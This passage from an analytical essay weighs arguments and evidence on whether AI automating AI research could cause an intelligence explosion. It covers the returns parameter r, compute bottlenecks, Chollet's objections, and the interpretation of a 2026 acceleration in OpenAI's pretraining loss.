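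Economists who model the explosion already allow for this, as Thorstad acknowledges. Their key parameter, usually written r, is the number of times software efficiency (how much a given amount of hardware can do) doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Once AIs do all the research, doubling efficiency also doubles the research workforce, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers or run them twice as fast.

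If r is 1.2, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2 to the power 1/1.2, or 1.78, to double efficiency again. Each doubling therefore takes 1.78 times as much new work as the one before, but the workforce doing it is twice as large. The doubling takes 1.78/2, or 0.89, times as long, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long, and progress slows down.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (first doubling = 1) |
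|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 |

The threshold is r = 1. Below it, AI research keeps improving AI, but more and more slowly. Ideas get harder to find in every row of the table, including the last, so declining research productivity doesn't by itself show that r is below 1.

In Thorstad's own example, computer chips, the effort needed to keep chip capacity doubling every two years grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. That is about 4 doublings of effort for more than 21 doublings of capacity, which makes r about 5, far above the level that an explosion requires. However, chips needed factories as well as ideas, and many forecasters thought the trend was ending or over when Thorstad wrote.

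The evidence is weaker for software. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, estimated in 2024 that r was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition, with a lot of uncertainty. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, made a central guess of 1.2 for AI software, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. They thought it more likely than not that automating the research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and fairly unlikely that it would compress more than ten. Their central guess is too close to the dividing line, and their range too wide, to support much confidence in either direction.

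Thorstad also objects to the size of the claim. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Growth like that rarely lasts. A well-known 1960 model of the world's population used the same sort of curve, which reached infinity in 2026. This is a good reason to doubt long extrapolations of accelerating growth, but a weaker reason to dismiss a short burst. Thorstad is also arguing against machines that surpass people by as much as people surpass mice, and breaking into a well-defended network requires much less than that.

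### Can better ideas replace experiments?

The calculation with r leaves out the computers that researchers use for experiments. If the number of chips is fixed, a larger workforce has to share them. Whether that holds back the explosion depends on a second parameter, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computation (σ). When σ is 0, every idea needs a fixed amount of experiment, so extra thinking is useless without extra chips. When σ is above 1, researchers can always make up for missing experiments by thinking more.

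Suppose thinking and computation start out equally important. Holding computation fixed and multiplying the amount of thinking gives these increases in the rate of research:

| σ | 1,000× more thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | no limit |

The top row is Amdahl's law with half the time spent waiting. In the lower rows, small changes in σ make a huge difference, so an estimate of σ would have to be very accurate to be of much use.

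The available data don't settle how well thinking can substitute for computation in AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, from spending and staffing at four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model put σ well above 1, which would make thinking a good substitute. When they accounted for useful experiments having to grow along with the largest models, the same data put σ near zero, which would mean almost no substitution.

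Researchers at Epoch AI have tended to stress the compute bottleneck. They point out that algorithmic progress has come while computation was growing very rapidly, so we don't know that it would continue without that growth. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues offer some support for this. They found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so a team limited to very small tests would have underrated the Transformer.

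Davidson replied for Forethought in 2025 that companies could run many small experiments and extrapolate from them. A careful team, for example, could have noticed from small tests that the Transformer's advantage was growing. Davidson also argued that the largest training runs had grown faster than companies' total computation, so companies could run fewer near-full-size experiments, yet algorithmic progress had not obviously slowed. He added that most published estimates of σ come from industries such as manufacturing, where a sudden increase in the number of thinkers couldn't redesign the work around what was scarce.

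In another 2025 argument, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland imagine a company with the usual number of chips but staff who get only a week to do a year's work. It would surely make far less progress. They ask why going faster should stop helping at exactly the speed human researchers happen to work.

This argument proves less than it seems to. With σ at 0.5, making the staff fifty times slower cuts progress about 25-fold, while making them fifty times faster doesn't even double it. The bottleneck model therefore also predicts that the slow company would do terribly. And the present balance isn't much of a coincidence, because companies choose how many chips to buy for researchers who think at human speed. The argument might still hold, because very fast researchers would reorganise their work, for example by spending a subjective month designing each experiment.

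### Chollet on brains in jars

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, made a broader objection in a 2017 essay. He argued that intelligence can't grow in isolation because it depends on a body, an environment and a culture. He also argued that general intelligence doesn't exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method beats chance across all possible problems. He added that science is already a self-improving system, yet seems to make only steady progress despite exponentially growing resources.

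Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the theorem averages over every possible world, including those where the past doesn't help predict the future. Our world has a great deal of regularity, so a mind can be good at an enormous range of real problems. Yudkowsky's example is that people can work on the Moon, which evolution never prepared them for, while an octopus can't. This part of the reply seems right.

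On culture, Yudkowsky points to AlphaGo Zero, which in three days of self-play surpassed the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. He says human civilisation also had no outside teacher and "taught itself by a certain sort of self-play".

That is true, but humanity's version of self-play took thousands of years, partly because people had to try things out in the world, where results come slowly. AlphaGo Zero could use the rules of Go to determine who had won each game. Lean can similarly check mathematical proofs, which may be why mathematics moved so fast in 2026. A medical researcher who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait to see how patients respond. Chollet's objection is therefore much stronger for fields like medicine than for mathematics. AI development lies in between, since its experiments run on computers but take weeks or months.

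Scientists' brains have stayed much the same throughout the steady progress of science. We can therefore learn from that history how better tools, more scientists and better methods affect progress, but it provides little evidence about the effect of better thinkers.

### A sevenfold acceleration with several explanations

If AI were already speeding up AI research, the effect might show up in AI companies' own measurements. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published one record of such measurements, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, on 22 November 2026. In it he argues that AI companies should compare models by their pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen.

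Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyse these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the model's effective number of choices for the next token shrank by about 2% a year before February and has shrunk by about 14% a year since. At those rates, the loss improved more in the nine months up to November than in the previous three years.

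Part of the contrast comes from how little loss had improved before. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress in between came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026, so OpenAI could have gotten some of the later improvement sooner by paying for bigger models.

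*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, offers an explanation for the bend in the curve that doesn't assume AI helped. It suggests that OpenAI, after struggling for two years to scale up its pretraining, fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then used computing power it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, very close to the bend, as two years of research arriving at once. gw doesn't insist on this explanation but thinks others should have to beat it, which seems fair.

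The measurement could also be misleading. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right, but says the figures may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens.

Broader measures of ability show no matching jump. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a note in which METR tentatively attributes this gap to differences in how well models use extra output tokens. A model may predict the next token much better without getting correspondingly more out of a long chain of reasoning.

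Models with about the same pretraining loss can also differ in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had similar pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishes Anthropic's loss curve and stresses that loss does not account for this stage.

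The scores of Anthropic's models on a broad capability index began rising about twice as fast in late 2025, and many people credit AI coding agents. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist disagrees in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores sped up by about the same factor in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still too weak to be responsible. Anthropic's speedup may have come from introducing reasoning models a year later.

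The loss figures therefore show that something improved OpenAI's pretraining very quickly in 2026, but not how much of the improvement came from more computation, better data or better algorithms, or who thought of the improvements. Experiments can separate some of these factors. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of the public training methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data was worth a 12-fold increase in computation, and better models were worth a 3.7-fold increase. They worked at a small scale, where some algorithmic gains hardly show. A company could run the same comparison on its own methods from before and after February 2026, and check its records to see which ideas came from AI.

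Pachocki expects the question to become easier to answer. According to Lorica, he thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, like the one in mathematics, as early as 2027. If AI is the cause, capability should rise faster than growth in chips and human staff can explain. Kaplan writes that developers must not allow this kind of self-improvement without human oversight.
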